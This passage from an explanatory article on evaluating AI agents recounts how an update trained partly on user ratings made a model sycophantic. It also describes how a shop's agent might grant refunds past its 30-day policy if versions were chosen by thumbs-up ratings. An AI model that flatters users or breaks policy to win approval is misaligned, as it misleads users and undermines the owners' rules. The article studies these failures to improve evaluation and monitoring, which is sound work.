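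The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy, and notes that user ratings can favour agreeable replies. This is probably a case of Goodhart's law. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so it was poorly suited to revealing the problem.

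Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the evals and A/B tests overrule the expert testers' impressions. That is a fair criticism of this launch, although OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evals and committed to blocking a launch over concerns about behaviour even when the measurements look good.

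The shop could make the same mistake with refunds. If it released whichever version of its agent got more thumbs-up ratings, it would favour one that refunds customers after the 30-day limit. It should also check whether each refund followed the policy.

These two incidents don't show how often evals miss harm. Companies are more likely to publish details of a failure that users noticed than of faults their evals caught before release.

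### What other methods catch

Anthropic recommends combining evals with several other methods. At the shop, they might catch these problems:

| Method | Problem it might catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Production monitoring, which tracks errors and other figures from the live agent | The refund tool fails on busy Saturday evenings | Customers meet the problem first |
| A/B test | More customers have to write again after using the new version | It is slow, and doesn't explain the difference |
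| User reports | Customers make a kind of request that nobody expected | Few people report problems, and most reports concern serious ones |
| Transcript review | The agent's answers are correct but hard to follow | It takes a lot of staff time |

An A/B test comes closest to measuring whether customers are better off, but it needs many customers. Suppose 10 per cent of refund customers now have to write again within a week, and the shop wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 12 per cent. It would need about 3,800 customers on each version, which would take more than five weeks at 200 refund conversations a day.

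The shop's suite can give a result overnight, before the new version serves any customers. It can include cases that are rare or too dangerous to wait for, such as someone trying to get another customer's address. A suite should therefore be the first to catch known faults, such as a change that makes the agent refund the whole order again.

Anthropic compares combining evaluation methods to the "Swiss cheese model" in safety engineering, in which each layer of protection has holes but another layer may cover them. This works only if the methods miss different problems. OpenAI's evals and A/B test both missed sycophancy, so adding more users to the same A/B test might only have made the company more confident in the update.

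It makes sense for the shop to run the suite first, then give the new version to a small share of customers while the staff watch the error figures and read a random sample of conversations. If the suite shows an improvement but more customers have to write in again, the staff should hold the release and read those customers' transcripts. The suite may be missing a common kind of request, or its grader may be passing answers that don't solve the customer's problem.
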